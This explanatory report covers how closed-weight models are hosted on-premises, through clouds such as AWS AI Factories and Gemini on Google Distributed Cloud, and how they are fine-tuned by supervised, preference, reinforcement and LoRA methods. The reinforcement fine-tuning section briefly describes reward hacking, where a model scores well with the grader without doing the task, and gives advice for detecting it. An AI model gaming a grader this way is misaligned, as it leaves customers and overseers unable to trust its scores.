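# Self-hosting and fine-tuning of closed-weight AI models, and what they change for competition, lock-in and safety

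## Closed weights and the usual ways of using a model

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, is a program that generates text using a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers process large amounts of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the program's output. To answer a question, the program converts the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Running a trained model this way is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

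OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the most capable models, keep the weights of those models secret and mostly sell access over the internet. That is enough for many customers. Others want to run the model on their own premises or train it further on their own data. Both uses conflict with keeping the weights secret, because a usable copy of the weights is a copy of the model.

### Why a copy of the weights amounts to the model

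The American research organisation RAND explained why weights are valuable in a 2024 study of how to protect them from theft. Training a leading model takes thousands of processor-years of computation, a huge amount of text and considerable engineering skill. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the weights are the product of that spending. Anyone who wants to reproduce them from scratch needs the same resources.

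Someone with a copy of the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power for inference. The architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, is a poor barrier because it is a small piece of information, many engineers have to know it, and a copyist might work it out from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or parts of words. At that rate, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The holder does need serious hardware, since a leading model's weights take up terabytes. But the holder has no technical need for further permission from the developer, and the developer cannot see what the holder does.

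### Closed-weight and open-weight models

A closed-weight model is one whose developer does not publish the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence. Open-weight models are often called "open source", usually inaccurately. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explained in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open source traditionally means the code and data are public too, and that most "open" AI releases leave out the training data or part of the code, so nobody outside can rebuild the model from scratch. Licences can also restrict how people use the weights, as Meta's Llama licences do.

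A company can release the weights of some models and keep others closed. OpenAI published the weights of its first language model, GPT-1. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the company and much of the industry kept weights closed from GPT-3 onward. By October 2023, OpenAI's stated position was that it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with its partner Microsoft, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. In August 2025, it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but kept its best models closed.

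Open-weight models mainly give users more control than closed ones. A company that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own machines, keep its data there, alter the model and use it for as long as it likes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, stresses that nobody can recall weights once they are published, that users can remove the safeguards much more easily, and that the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. With a closed model, whoever runs it can apply a fix for every user at once.

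So a customer who wants full control can already use an open-weight model, but gives up some capability. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The gap is wider in some fields, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. A lag like that probably matters little to a firm that sorts insurance claims, but a good deal to one that needs to find security flaws in its software before an attacker does.

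### The two ordinary routes

The simplest way to use a closed model is through an interface offered by its provider, the company that developed the model and sets the terms of its use. This may be a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's software send requests and receive answers. In this case the provider is also the host, the party that operates the machines on which the model runs.

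The other route is to buy access from a cloud company that resells the model. Many businesses already keep their data with such a company, have a contract with it and have checked its security, so buying a model there saves a round of procurement. Who hosts the model depends on the product. For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Claude in two forms that are easy to confuse. AWS runs the inference on Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers, while Anthropic runs it on Claude Platform on AWS, where AWS handles the login and billing. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS* compares the two, and the table adds Anthropic's own API.

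| | Anthropic's own API | Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs inference | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
| Who processes prompts and answers | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
| Who sends the bill | Anthropic | AWS | AWS |
| Who manages usage limits | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
| When new features arrive | At launch | Usually the same day | On AWS's schedule |

On Amazon Bedrock, model providers hand their models over to AWS. AWS deploys each provider's models in a separate account that the provider cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that the company's staff cannot access the machines that run Claude on Bedrock. Customers can use the service without an Anthropic account. "Closed" therefore means that the developer chooses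 who runs the model, even if that is another company. Until recently, developers chose a few very large cloud companies.

Anthropic still sets conditions on the use of its models through AWS. For many Claude models, AWS stores neither prompts nor answers. For the Fable models, the most capable ones on general sale, Anthropic requires that somebody be able to check for misuse. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, AWS therefore keeps the text for up to 30 days, its staff may read it, and Anthropic does not receive it. Customers that refuse these terms cannot use the Fable models unless they qualify for an exemption.

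Like Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS is billed through AWS, but it has features that Anthropic lists as missing from Bedrock, such as running code and searching the web on the provider's servers. However, AWS treats it as a third-party product, not covered by the certifications and audits of AWS's own services, and advises customers who need that coverage to choose Bedrock. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS can keep inference within the United States, at a 10 percent surcharge, or allow it to run anywhere in the world. Bedrock can keep requests within the European Union, Japan or Australia, and in some places within a single region. A German bank whose prompts have to stay in the EU can therefore use Claude through Bedrock but not through Claude Platform on AWS.

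By any of these routes, a customer can choose among models, write standing instructions, supply documents with each request, connect the model to its own software and log what its employees ask. Some providers have also sold further training through an interface while keeping the weights to themselves. But the customer cannot inspect or copy the weights, move the model to a machine it chooses, or keep it running after the host switches it off.

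### Who asks for more, and why

The most common complaint is that some data may not leave a site. Cornelißen wrote in *Claude on-premises* (2026) that having to send prompts to somebody else's cloud often ruled out closed models for banks, public authorities and others under such rules. Choosing the cloud region does not help an organisation that must keep its data in its own building. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) gives the same reason for AWS's decision, announced that December, to offer Anthropic's and OpenAI's models inside customers' own data centres.

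It is hard to tell how many customers are in this position. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes work with more than 100 customers, in finance, healthcare, law, telecoms, the public sector and other fields, on a system that uses cloud storage under the customer's control to keep the records needed to spot misuse. This is decent evidence that large, regulated buyers care who holds their data, but weaker evidence that they want to run the model, since a customer can hold its own records while someone else runs the model.

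Customers of a shared service also compete for limited capacity, which the host rations. On Claude Platform on AWS, each usage tier has a monthly spending cap, and once a customer reaches it, requests fail until the next month begins or Anthropic grants a higher tier. Bedrock starts customers at 2 million input tokens a minute, and Anthropic must approve any increase above 5 million, so it keeps some control over capacity even where AWS is the host. Scarcity makes the competition worse, and Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, whose estimates appear in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A company with machines reserved for its own use knows how much capacity it has, but it also pays for them when they sit idle and cannot easily get more when it is busy.

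Customers also risk losing access to a model they depend on. Providers regularly retire models, setting a date after which they no longer serve them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by late 2026 Anthropic had marked it as deprecated, the stage before retirement. Using a reseller does not remove the risk, because resellers set their own retirement dates, which can differ from the provider's, as Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* warns. A company that has spent months checking how one model handles medical notes has to start checking again with its successor, even if the successor scores better on average.

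The terms for using a model can change even when the model doesn't. In June 2026 the security research firm Securosis accused AWS of breaking its promise that model providers would never see Bedrock customers' data, a promise that had drawn regulated companies and European organisations to the service. AWS now states that it shares no content with providers, and it labels the setting that would permit sharing "legacy". Customers seem to have got back most of what they wanted, but they had no say in either change. People who want a model under their own control tend to object to this.

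The last reason is that a prompt sometimes cannot change a model's behaviour enough. Customers normally steer a model through its prompt, the instructions and examples sent with each request. This is often effective with current models, but a model may know too little of a minority language, or may not keep to the conventions of a specialised kind of legal drafting. The customer may then want fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning changes the numbers used to compute the answers, either by adjusting the model's own weights or by adding a small set of new ones.

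Requests of this kind raise three questions. Does a provider compete better if it lets customers host or fine-tune its closed models? Does a company that builds its products on such a model become more or less dependent on the provider? And does the model stay safe when it runs where the provider cannot monitor it, or after a customer has changed its behavior?

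## What counts as self-hosting

Self-hosting a model means running it on machines that the customer, not the provider, controls. Control has several parts, though, and the companies that now put closed models on customers' premises hand over some parts and keep others. Four questions tell the arrangements apart:

1. Where do the machines stand?
2. Who operates them?
3. Who can read the weights?
4. Who can update or withdraw the model?

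A firm that runs a downloaded open-weight model on servers in its own building controls all of this, while a firm that uses Claude through Anthropic's API controls none of it. On-premises versions of closed models give the firm some control, and how much varies from one to another.

### Why the four answers can differ

The location of the machines determines where prompts and answers travel. A hospital that may not send patient records off site can still use a model if inference happens in the building. Nearby machines also help in a factory, where software may have to react to sensor readings without waiting for a distant data centre.

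But the customer doesn't have to own the building. AWS will install AI Factories, its on-premises product, in space the customer leases from a co-location provider (a company that rents out room for servers), according to AWS's FAQ. A team can also control a model without owning any machines. According to AWS, the developers of Meltemi, a Greek language model released in March 2024, used its infrastructure to train the open-weight Mistral-7B further on 28.5 billion tokens of Greek. The team was free to share the resulting weights even though it had rented the machines, and anyone can get Meltemi from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

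The host installs the machines, replaces failed parts, applies security patches, starts and stops the software, and decides who may log in. Two companies can share the job, for example if one repairs the hardware and the other manages the software. The host has considerable practical power because it can turn the model off and, unless a technical barrier prevents it, see the data that passes through the model.

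Reading the weights here means obtaining them in a usable form. A customer may have the provider's files on its own disk but be unable to use them without the provider's software, because the files are encrypted. Such files are about as useful to the customer as an API.

The power to update or withdraw a model can help or harm the customer. A customer that has finished checking a model wants it to stay unchanged, but if it learns of a dangerous flaw, it wants a fix immediately. Whoever can install that fix can also install a version the customer didn't ask for, or remove the old one. According to Cornelißen, a customer could lose a model running in its own data centre because of a change in the terms of use, the model's retirement or an export ban.

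Who can withdraw a model depends largely on who has access to its weights. If the customer has a usable copy, the provider has no technical means of taking it back. The provider can end the licence and go to court, which would matter to a customer such as a bank, but the model keeps working in the meantime. A customer without a usable copy depends on whoever has one, wherever the model runs. A buyer worried about losing a model therefore needs to know about access to the weights first. If the only concern is confidential data, the buyer can start with where the model runs and who operates it.

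### What the usual labels leave out

"On-premises" describes only a location, and even that can be misleading. In April 2025, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, Microsoft let customers bring its cloud interfaces closer to their data but had no on-premises version of its OpenAI service. A customer could therefore have had a Microsoft product on site and still have sent its prompts off site.

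"Private" usually means that strangers don't share the machines or the network, which may be in the customer's building or the provider's. TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* compares an AI Factory, which is installed in the customer's building, to a private AWS region (a region is a group of AWS data centres in one area). Google Cloud's "virtual private cloud" is an isolated network on machines in Google's buildings. A private system can also serve more than one organisation. The buyer of an AI Factory can share it with a group of its choosing, such as several agencies of one government.

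"Sovereign" is even vaguer. AWS's security staff argue that the location of data is only part of sovereignty, which also depends on "who can access it and under what condition". That is a fair answer to anyone who asks only for a data centre in the right country, but it covers the data and leaves out the model. A ministry could have complete control over its records and still lose access to the model it uses to process them. Cornelißen separates the two issues in assessing Claude in AI Factories. He thinks customers there get a much better answer than in the cloud on whether the provider sees their data, but not on whether they could carry on if the provider became unwilling to supply them or lost permission to.

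The term "self-hosted" can leave it unclear who operates the machines, because a product has several parts and the customer may host only some of them. An AI agent, for example, is a program in which a model carries out a series of steps using software tools. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic has let customers run its Managed Agents in their own networks, with a model they choose, since November 2026. A customer can host an agent this way while the model behind it runs on someone else's machines.

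### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Until 2025, companies that refused to send data to a cloud were limited to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama or the Chinese developer DeepSeek's. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that many of his clients were using or testing these models and that he saw nothing wrong with that. But a company that also wanted a leading developer's newest model, with safeguards and some protection from legal liability, could not get one without sending data to a cloud.

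In April 2025 Google announced that Gemini would be available on Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), which runs Google's cloud software outside Google's data centres. TechTarget called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model offered this way. At the time, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI supported such use for their latest models. GDC has connected and air-gapped versions, which divide control differently.

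In the connected form, the customer buys, installs and maintains the servers, which must match a hardware configuration that Google has certified for Gemini. Google supplies, deploys and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated section of the server whose memory the hardware keeps encrypted. The customer's programs reach the model at an address on the local network, where they can send chat requests or list the available models, and prompts and answers stay on the premises.

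Here the customer owns the servers rather than just housing another company's equipment. If Google ended the service, the customer would keep the servers and could presumably run an open-weight model on them. The customer would lose Gemini, however, because Google manages the software and the customer never had the weights in usable form.

The air-gapped form has no connection to outside networks and runs on purpose-built hardware that Google supplies, according to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026). The customer therefore has less say over the equipment than in the connected form, but Google cannot watch requests, push out a new version or switch the model off remotely. Somebody has to bring each update into the building, which gives the customer at least a chance to refuse it. The model could still stop running, because a supplier can build an expiry date into software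 or require a new licence key to keep it working.

How close air-gapped Gemini comes to self-hosting depends on who runs the equipment from day to day, which Sambi doesn't say. If Google's employees run it, the customer in effect has a Google data centre with no connection to outside networks. If the customer's staff run it, this is probably the nearest thing to a self-hosted closed model that a leading developer has put on general sale.

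SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Google made the air-gapped form generally available in August 2025, while the connected form was still in preview. At the time, the platform offered Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. In April 2026 Google brought its latest Flash models to connected customers on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, again as a preview. Flash is the faster and cheaper line of Gemini models, so those customers did not necessarily get the best model Google sold in its cloud.

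SiliconANGLE names five early adopters. Three are Singaporean state bodies: the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, GovTech Singapore, and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency. The others are the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and the firm Liquid C2. There is little evidence of what they did with Gemini. Ang Chee Wee, the Home Team agency's chief AI officer, spoke of what the product "will allow" the agency to do and accurately called it a managed platform.

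Samsung SDS made a firmer statement in Google's April 2026 announcement, because it was about improvements the company said it had already seen. Its chief executive, Junhee Lee, said that running Gemini locally had improved the company's manufacturing by helping with quality control and predicting when machines would need maintenance. He gave no figures.

Dekate expected most companies' AI to run in the cloud eventually, with on-premises models handling the data that could never move there.

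### Claude in AWS AI Factories

AWS launched AI Factories on 2 December 2025 for governments and large companies that wanted AI equipment in their own data centres. AWS (2025) promised both "complete separation and operating independence" and integration with its other services, which are hard to fully combine. On 2 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that Claude would run in AI Factories, the first time Claude models had run inside customers' data centres, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026).

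The customer provides space, power and cooling. AWS supplies the chips, either its own Trainium or Nvidia's, along with networking and storage, and runs all of it. AWS expects to need three to six months after the customer hands over the prepared data centre. It has no price list and quotes a price after assessing the site with the customer. Moving to a newer generation of chips later requires an addendum to the contract.

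Suppose a bank employee asks Claude to check a contract. The request goes to Amazon Bedrock, which runs inside the AI Factory. The chips there compute the answer, which comes back to the employee without leaving the building. Engineers call the equipment that handles this traffic the data plane. Data leaves it only if the bank connects its work to services elsewhere in AWS, such as ordinary cloud storage.

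The bank's administrators, however, manage the AI Factory through AWS's public cloud. Each AI Factory belongs to a parent region of that cloud and appears in the region's console and interfaces beside AWS's own data centres. Business Quarter stresses that local inference therefore doesn't make the service independent of the public cloud. Cornelißen also found that neither AWS nor Anthropic described a way to run an AI Factory air-gapped, without a network connection.

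Customers may not operate the equipment, because AWS states in its FAQ that "only AWS personnel are authorized" to do so. A customer has some say over who those personnel are, since AWS can agree to employ only local staff of a given nationality or with a given security clearance. The customer also decides which accounts may use the AI Factory, can keep encryption keys outside AWS, and can arrange for audits of access to its data. AWS says the hardware gives its staff no way to log in to the servers or read their memory. Cornelißen found no independent check of this claim, but if it is true, the customer's data is well protected even from AWS.

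None of these rights covers the model. Customers can choose among Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, but can use Fable only in countries the sellers select. They get new models when those models appear in AWS's regions. Amazon says that AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic, which suggests that Anthropic would not have allowed the weights into other companies' buildings without those requirements. Cornelißen found no statement that customers own the weights or can take them elsewhere. In his view, AWS and Anthropic still control the system even though it is in the customer's building.

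AWS will run an AI Factory for very different kinds of buyer. Amazon names three organisations in connection with Claude: Akbank, a Turkish bank; Forlex, a Brazilian company that makes software for law firms; and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled energy company. Another buyer, Humain, seems much more like a new cloud business than a company that wants a server room for confidential files, since it describes its project as the start of a "multi-gigawatt journey" that will serve demand for computing at home and abroad.

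Probably none of the three was already using Claude on-premises when the news came out. Wheatley (2026) wrote in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that Akbank was using it for customer support and risk management, but Amazon says the three are "looking to" bring Claude on-premises. Amazon had every reason to announce a working customer if it had one, so its weaker claim is more likely to be right. The companies' statements, published by AWS, fit this reading. Forlex calls AI Factories a natural next step and mentions Claude, while Petrobras praises AI Factories in general and doesn't mention Claude. Amazon named no European customer, although European organisations have been among the loudest in asking for this kind of control.

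### Which OpenAI models come to AI Factories

AWS's product page confirms Business Quarter's report that AI Factories will also carry OpenAI's models. AWS offers them through Bedrock, like Claude, "with inference running entirely within your own data center". The page doesn't name the OpenAI models, so it's unclear whether they include closed ones, since OpenAI also has open-weight models.

If AWS means only gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the offer adds little beyond convenience, since any company with suitable servers could already run those models. If it means GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI, like Anthropic, has allowed the weights of a leading closed model to be installed in customers' buildings.

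The closed models seem more likely, because Business Quarter describes the models as proprietary and AWS says it works with closed-weight providers to make their models available in AI Factories. OpenAI's closed models were also a normal part of Bedrock by then. Amazon (2026) records a limited preview in April and general releases of the GPT-5.6 models in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

But a model that is available on Bedrock won't necessarily be available in every AI Factory, as the limits on Fable show. Even on Bedrock, OpenAI offers its specialised cybersecurity models only to customers that qualify. A buyer that wants to run Astra on its own premises should make sure the contract names the model.

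### Licensed models on rented machines

C# Corner's *Google Cloud Expands Vertex AI with Self-Deployable Proprietary Models in Your VPC* describes nearly the reverse of an AI Factory. Google Cloud lets customers deploy closed models from smaller developers inside the customers' own virtual private clouds. The customer picks a model from a catalogue, buys a commercial licence through Google's marketplace and starts the model in its private network with one click. It chooses the machine type, the region and the rules for adding machines when demand rises, and it pays for what it uses.

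The first set included Jamba Large 1.6, a language model from AI21 Labs, and Codestral 25.01, a coding model from the French developer Mistral. More specialised models included one that clones voices, one that turns flat images into three-dimensional models, and one that screens text for harmful content. The set included none of the large American developers' leading models.

An AI Factory is housed in the customer's building, but AWS runs the machines. Codestral on Google Cloud runs on machines in Google's buildings. Google maintains the hardware, while the customer runs the model, deciding when to start and stop it and how many machines it gets. Google accurately calls these models "self-deployable". This arrangement would not work for a hospital whose records may not leave the site, but it might suit a software company that mainly wants its own capacity and a private network.

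It is less clear whether a customer can open the weight files. C# Corner calls the models proprietary and mentions the licence, but doesn't address this. Access could differ greatly between licences that look alike on an invoice. One might provide a sealed package that stops working when the customer stops paying, while another might provide readable weights under a contract that limits their use.

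A customer with readable weights could move the model to its own premises, keep an old version and train it further, and only the law would make it follow the licence terms. This is self-hosting in every practical respect, even though the model is still closed. A smaller developer may be more willing to sell such a licence than OpenAI or Anthropic, since it has less to lose from a leak and needs the customers more.

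### Open weights as the end point

An open-weight model on the customer's own machines gives the customer all four kinds of control. A recent example is Amazon's Ergo, which was covered in *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* (Moore, 2026) the same week that Claude came to AI Factories. Customers who have already downloaded Ergo can keep using their copy even if Amazon publishes a better version or loses interest in the model.

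A customer that wants complete control has to buy its own servers, storage, memory and networking equipment and employ engineers to set everything up and keep it running, as Wheatley points out. Manufacturers such as Dell, HPE and Lenovo sell products similar to AI Factories that cover part of this, and TechTarget describes the market as crowded. A company with few engineers to spare may reasonably prefer less control and round-the-clock support.

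Open weights don't by themselves make a deployment self-hosted. In December 2026 Hetzner, a German hosting company, started a service that Cornelißen recommends to people who want to use open models through a European supplier. Hetzner's customers send their prompts to Hetzner's machines, much as Anthropic's customers send theirs to Anthropic's. But a customer that leaves Hetzner can run the same model with another host or on its own machines, whereas one that leaves Anthropic and its resellers loses access to Claude.

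Open and closed models can run in the same racks. AI Factories customers can deploy their own models there, and according to SiliconANGLE, GDC supports Google's open Gemma models and customers' own models. Suppose a bank runs Claude and Ergo side by side in an AI Factory. Both run in the bank's building, on machines that AWS staff maintain. If AWS removed the equipment, the bank would lose Claude but keep its copy of Ergo, though it would need other hardware to run it.

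### Which offers deserve the name

The table lists the arrangements from least to most control over the model. "Not offered" means the sellers describe no way for the customer to obtain usable weights.

| Arrangement | Where the machines stand | Who operates them | Can the customer read the weights? | Who can update or withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in AWS AI Factories | Customer's site, owned or leased | AWS | Not offered | AWS and Anthropic |
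| Gemini on GDC, connected | Customer's site | Customer maintains the hardware, Google manages the software | Not offered | Google |
| Gemini on GDC, air-gapped | Customer's site | Unstated; Google supplies the hardware | Not offered | Google makes the updates but cannot send them over a network |
| Codestral and other licensed models on Google Cloud | Google's data centres | Customer runs the model, Google the hardware | Unstated | Customer, while the licence lasts |
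| Licence with readable weights | Customer's choice | Customer | Yes | Customer, within the licence |
| Open-weight model at an outside host | Host's data centre | Host | Yes, as can anyone | Host, but the customer can move the model elsewhere |
| Open-weight model on the customer's machines | Customer's site | Customer | Yes, as can anyone | Customer |

Claude in an AI Factory is on-premises but not self-hosted, because AWS is the host, as it is for Bedrock in the cloud. The customer has bought a private cloud installed on its own site. That is probably enough for an organisation whose only problem is that its data may not leave the building.

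The connected form of Gemini is only partly self-hosted. The customer owns and repairs the hardware, but Google owns and manages everything that turns it into a Gemini server. "Managed software on the customer's servers" is therefore a more accurate description than "self-hosted". The air-gapped form counts as self-hosted if the customer's staff run it. Otherwise, it is a private cloud disconnected from outside networks.

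Licensed models on Google Cloud are self-hosted in a loose sense, like a database that a company runs on rented servers. Engineers often use the term this way, which is harmless as long as nobody concludes that the data is on the customer's own machines. A model licensed with readable weights, or an open-weight model, is fully self-hosted once the customer runs it on machines under its own control.

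By this test, neither Anthropic's offer in AI Factories nor Google's connected version lets a customer keep using the model after the provider withdraws it. Air-gapped Gemini might, for a while, if the software has no built-in expiry. A company that needs the same model in five years, whatever happens to its supplier, has to get readable weights, and for now that usually means choosing an open-weight model.

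## What counts as fine-tuning access

A customer can change how a closed model behaves without hosting it. Usually, the customer supplies examples, the provider or a cloud company trains the model further on them, and the customer sends requests to the new version without ever receiving its weights.

OpenAI, which ran the best-known service of this kind, will accept its last training jobs in January 2027. Google opened newer models to the same kind of training during the autumn of 2026. What a fine-tuning job involves may help explain why the two companies moved in opposite directions.

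### A fine-tuning job from start to finish

An insurer might want a model that reads a customer's letter and returns one of 40 claim codes. A general model can interpret a letter about a burst pipe, but it has no information about how this insurer files a frozen pipe differently from a rusty one. The insurer's employees know the difference and have already assigned codes to thousands of old letters.

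On OpenAI's platform, the insurer puts these examples in a text file, one per line, each with a letter and the right code. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. If 50 make no difference, OpenAI advises rethinking the task or the prompt before adding more. The insurer also keeps some letters out of the file so it can later use them to compare the tuned model with the original.

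The insurer uploads the file, which OpenAI may reject as unsafe, and starts a job by choosing a base model, the file and a training method. The job can take minutes or hours. OpenAI's software goes through the whole file several times and saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass. The insurer can use the last three checkpoints. An earlier one may work better than the final one, because a model can improve for a while and then overfit, which means it begins to memorise the examples and gets worse at letters it hasn't seen.

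Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so OpenAI tests the tuned model before the customer may use it. The tests cover 13 categories, such as threats, instructions for self-harm and advice on breaking the law. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. This may also block legitimate uses, such as a model that summarises accident reports, because the violence category covers content that depicts physical injury.

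If the model passes, the insurer receives a name for it, such as "ft:gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14:openai::BTz2REMH". The insurer's software uses that name in its requests instead of the base model's, and little else has to change.

### Supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning

The insurer's job is an example of supervised fine-tuning, in which every example contains the answer the model should give. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the tokens in the right answer. The quantity that training tries to reduce is called the loss:

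L = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the right answer, and each p is the probability the model assigns to a token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the model assigns a probability of 1 to every right token, the loss is zero.

Say the right claim code has three tokens, and the untrained model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The loss is then about 0.77. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.13. The training software calculates how a small change in each adjustable weight would affect the loss, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next examples.

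The formula rewards the model for reproducing one answer. That is fine for a claim code but less suitable for a reply to an angry policyholder, because there are many good replies and the example contains only one. Google Cloud recommends supervised tuning for tasks whose output is fairly simple and easy to define, such as classification or pulling names out of a document.

Preference fine-tuning suits the angry policyholder better. Each example contains two replies to the same letter, and the insurer marks the one it prefers. OpenAI's method is direct preference optimisation, whose loss for one pair is:

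L = −log σ(β × [(log p(a) − log p₀(a)) − (log p(b) − log p₀(b))])

In this formula, a is the preferred reply and b the rejected one. The model in training gives them probabilities p(a) and p(b), and p₀ is the corresponding probability before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At the start, p and p₀ are equal, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. The insurer only has to recognise the better of two replies rather than write a perfect one, though Google expects customers to need hundreds or thousands of such pairs.

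In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer defines a grader, a program that scores answers. The model produces answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely in order to maximise the average score. The customer can therefore use this method even when they can't write good answers in advance.

The results depend heavily on the grader. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a puzzle in which the model must put arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9 to make 100. Its example file gives the solution 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 × 9. A grader that compares text would give this answer a 1 and everything else a 0, including 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 × 8 + 9, which is also correct. A grader that calculates the result would accept both. Microsoft lets customers write graders in Python, use another language model as the judge, or combine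 several scores in one formula.

Models can also learn to get high scores from the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Microsoft advises comparing scores on the training prompts with scores on a separate set, because a wide gap may indicate reward hacking. Training can also get expensive, since the model has to generate many answers and the grader has to score them. Microsoft pauses a job when its cost reaches $5,000, but sets no further limit if the customer resumes it.

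Reinforcement tuning matters most for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Google's supervised tuning trains such a model on the final answers but not the reasoning, so Google Cloud suggests turning the reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting, for tasks the model has been tuned on. Reinforcement tuning trains the reasoning too, and Google says a few dozen to a few hundred prompts are often enough. A company that wants better tax advice from a reasoning model would probably choose it, while the insurer with its claim codes would gain little.

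### Adapters

Adjusting every weight in the model for each customer is expensive, so providers often train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leave the base model unchanged. The most common kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. Take a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which contains about 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

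W′ = W + BA

B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 weights, so the adapter adds 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many as W contains. The product BA is as large as W and can change every entry in it, but every change must be a combination of 16 basic patterns, so the adapter's rank is 16. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but needs more weights.

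The saving also helps the host. If each weight takes two bytes, W takes up about 34 megabytes and its adapter about a quarter of a megabyte. A host can therefore keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply the insurer's adapter to the insurer's requests and a bank's adapter to the bank's. Without adapters, the host would need a separate copy of the whole model for each customer.

Google's reinforcement tuning trains a LoRA adapter, and its supervised tuning also learns additional weights used alongside the original model. Google says full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights, can produce higher quality on very complex tasks but costs more to train and run.

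### What the customer can use, and what it can't take away

The tuned model is private in that other customers can't call it. When AWS offered tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, for example, it made a separate copy of the model that only the customer could access, according to its *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). OpenAI's customers also get training metrics, can compare checkpoints, and can start another job from a tuned model.

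Customers who fine-tune a closed model don't get a file of weights. If OpenAI gave a customer a fully tuned GPT-4.1, it would be giving away GPT-4.1 with a few changes. An adapter would give away much less, but it can't answer anything without the base model. Google lets customers hold the encryption keys that protect their tuned models, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. A customer could presumably make its tuned model unusable by withdrawing the key, but couldn't run the model anywhere else.

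Some training services return the weights because they work with open-weight models. One is Tinker, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The customer writes the training program and supplies the data, Tinker runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can download the resulting adapter. The base model is also publicly downloadable, so the customer can combine the two on its own servers or at another host. The training may be almost identical to a job at Google, with the same kind of adapter and the same examples, but the customer can keep the resulting model.

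Microsoft offers paid fine-tuning of both closed models from OpenAI and open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Meta's Llama 3.3, on one platform. A buyer who wants to take the tuned model elsewhere needs an open-weight base model and a service that lets customers export what they have trained.

### Prompting, retrieval and earlier checkpoints

Companies often say they have "trained" a model on their data when they have only changed what goes into the prompt. An insurer, for example, could describe its 40 codes in the prompt and add a few examples. It could also use retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in the insurer's manual and adds them to each request. Neither method changes the model's weights. If the insurer revises its manual, a retrieval system can use the new rules the same day, while a tuned model may keep applying the old ones until someone retrains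 it.

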